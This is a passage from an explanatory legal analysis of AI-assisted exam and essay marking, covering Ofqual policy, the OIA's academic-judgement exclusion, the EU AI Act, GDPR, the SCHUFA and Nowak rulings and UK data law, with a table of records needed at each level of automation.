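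The association argues from accuracy and consistency, but Bauckham's natural-justice argument would apply even to a very accurate machine, so more evidence of agreement won't settle the matter by itself. RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* observes that some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow. RM sells marking software, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the observation fits the American experience at level 5.

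### Universities and the protection for academic judgement

Ofqual doesn't regulate degrees. A university student in England or Wales who has exhausted the university's own appeals can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). But under the Higher Education Act 2004, the OIA can't consider any part of a complaint that concerns academic judgement. Jim Dickinson argues in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) that universities may lose this protection without noticing.

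The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where "the opinion of an academic expert is essential". A decision doesn't qualify merely because an academic made it. The OIA can examine the facts of a case and whether the process was fair. Dickinson argues that although students can't dispute an expert's view of an essay, they can dispute whether an expert formed one. Who or what decided the mark is a question of fact, so the OIA could investigate it.

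In a case the OIA summarised in July 2025, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation, which the university denied. In the OIA's view, what the marker said about marking the work could reasonably count for more than an AI-detection tool's result. That finding depended on the marker being able to describe marking the dissertation. Dickinson points out that the marker's account changes once AI is an official part of the process.

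At level 2, a lecturer who decided the mark alone can still give the same account, and the use of AI raises doubts about the feedback at most. At level 3, whether the lecturer can give that account depends on what they did. Dickinson cites the Greek experiment and Williamson's view that a full human review brings no efficiency gain. He concludes that marking is faster only when the academic doesn't really redo the thinking, and that the judgement is then no longer theirs. That is a little too strong, because a lecturer can save time on typing or on finding an arithmetic slip and still judge the work. But the argument does apply to a lecturer who saves time by not reading the work.

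At levels 4 and 5, a university could argue that its academics exercised their judgement when they wrote the mark scheme, tested the model and approved it. A multiple-choice test marked by a scanner similarly relies on the judgement of the academic who wrote the key. This argument works for short answers such as "oxygen", where the key determines every mark. It is much weaker for essays, because the mark scheme leaves much of the judgement to the model.

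Losing the protection might harm a university less than it seems. The OIA would be finding that no academic had judged the essay, so the natural remedy is for an academic to judge it, not for the OIA to choose a mark. That would take about three minutes for one student, but 500 hours for the cohort if the same finding applied to everyone whose work the machine had marked.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't ban machine marking, but it classes certain uses of AI as high-risk and imposes duties on the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and on the deployer, which would be the school, university or exam board. Annex III includes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes at any level of education, even when those outcomes are used to steer a student's learning, so practice work isn't automatically outside the high-risk class. Software that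 only follows rules written by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI.

Levels 3, 4 and 5 fit the high-risk description. Level 1 may be exempt under Article 6(3), which covers systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they don't materially influence the decision. Systems that detect deviations from earlier patterns of decisions can qualify, provided they aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives the example of software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their own grading pattern.

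A level 1 system should qualify for the exemption if examiners finish marking before the comparison and a person reviews each alert. Alerts about examiners are riskier than alerts about scripts, because the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and EU law defines profiling to include automated evaluation of someone's performance at work. Annex III also separately covers AI used to monitor and evaluate workers. A severity score for each examiner comes close to both profiling and worker evaluation, even though Recital 53 uses checking a teacher's grading as an example of an exempt system. An exam board that wants to rely on the exemption would be safer using AI to flag scripts for a second reading than to rank examiners.

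Whether Level 2 is exempt depends on whether the lecturer assesses the essay before the AI does. Turning a lecturer's notes into paragraphs arguably improves the result of a completed human activity, which is another exempt use. If the AI assesses the essay first, its draft can influence the mark, so an exemption is harder to justify.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to read every answer. EU law could therefore permit essay marking at level 5 that Ofqual's rules forbid, if the people overseeing it had real control.

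Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer has to explain the role of the system and the main elements of the decision. A university could easily explain the system's role, but it shouldn't simply paste in the model's own rationale to explain the decision.

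Under Article 25, an organisation that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can become its provider. A university that builds its own essay marker on a commercial chatbot could take on the provider's duties, including technical documentation and risk management.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses until 2 December 2027. The Act can apply to organisations outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU, so an English exam board with candidates at a school in Madrid can't assume it is exempt.

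### Data protection law

Data protection law applies to marking. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, all with safeguards. A final examination that decides university entry probably has such effects, while a weekly quiz probably doesn't.

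A university might not be able to rely on the argument that its lecturers decide and the supplier's software only suggests. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar argument in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a person whom a lender then refused a loan, and it argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, the person would have been stuck, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency said it had decided nothing.

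Hannah could be stuck in the same way between a lecturer who can't explain the suggested mark of 11 and a supplier that says it only made a suggestion. But the ruling concerned credit, and applying it to marks takes some care. A high rate of confirmed suggestions wouldn't prove that a lecturer drew strongly on them, so a court would also need records of how much time the lecturer spent and which planted errors they caught.

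In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that people subject to automated decisions can ask for an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A made-up rationale, however clear, doesn't meet that requirement. Students may also be able to obtain more of the record than universities expect. In the 2017 *Nowak* case, the court decided that an examiner's comments on a script are the candidate's personal data. A machine's mark for Hannah's essay is probably her personal data too, even if the university never released it, so at level 1 she might discover that the software had given her a 14.

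The UK changed its version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A significant decision of this kind is usually lawful as long as the organisation tells the person about it and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health information.

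The test matters most at level 3. Reading an essay and then agreeing with the suggested 11 is surely meaningful involvement, but it's doubtful that clicking "confirm" after 36 seconds counts, because that is too little time to read the essay. At level 4, no person is involved in marking the answers that the machine keeps, but it isn't obvious that the mark for one answer is a significant decision when people mark the rest of the paper. At level 5, a UK university could probably comply with data protection law by telling students about the machine and having a person review any mark they dispute, but its claim to academic judgement would still be weak.

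| Level | Legal position | Records needed to defend a mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The ordinary rules on reviews and academic judgement apply. | The script, the mark scheme, the examiner's mark and their results on seeds |
| 1 | Ofqual supports it. The AI Act's exemption probably covers checks on completed marking, but AI that rates examiners may be high-risk. | As at level 0, plus the alert, every mark given to the script, and the reviewer's reason for keeping or changing the mark |
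| 2 | A person's judgement still decides the mark. In the EU, a draft that assesses the work before the marker does may be high-risk. | The mark and its main reason, saved before the draft appeared, plus the AI's draft and the edited comment |
| 3 | Ofqual's position is unclear. Academic judgement and data protection both depend on what the person really did. The AI Act's high-risk class applies. | The suggested mark, the person's own mark and when they entered it, the time spent on the answer, a reason tied to the mark scheme, and catch rates on planted errors |
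| 4 | For answers that only AI marks, it probably breaks Ofqual's rule, and a university's claim to academic judgement is weak. The AI Act's high-risk class applies. | The route and confidence of each answer, the threshold and who approved it, the model version, the exact text it received, and results from random checks of the answers it kept |
| 5 | Ofqual allows fixed rules set by experts but forbids AI as the sole marker. For AI marking of essays, a university's claim to academic judgement is weakest here, data protection safeguards apply if the result is significant, and the AI Act's high-risk class applies. | As at level 4 for every answer, plus the approval trial, the log of faults and version changes, the supplier contract, and the name and findings of the person who re-marks a disputed answer |
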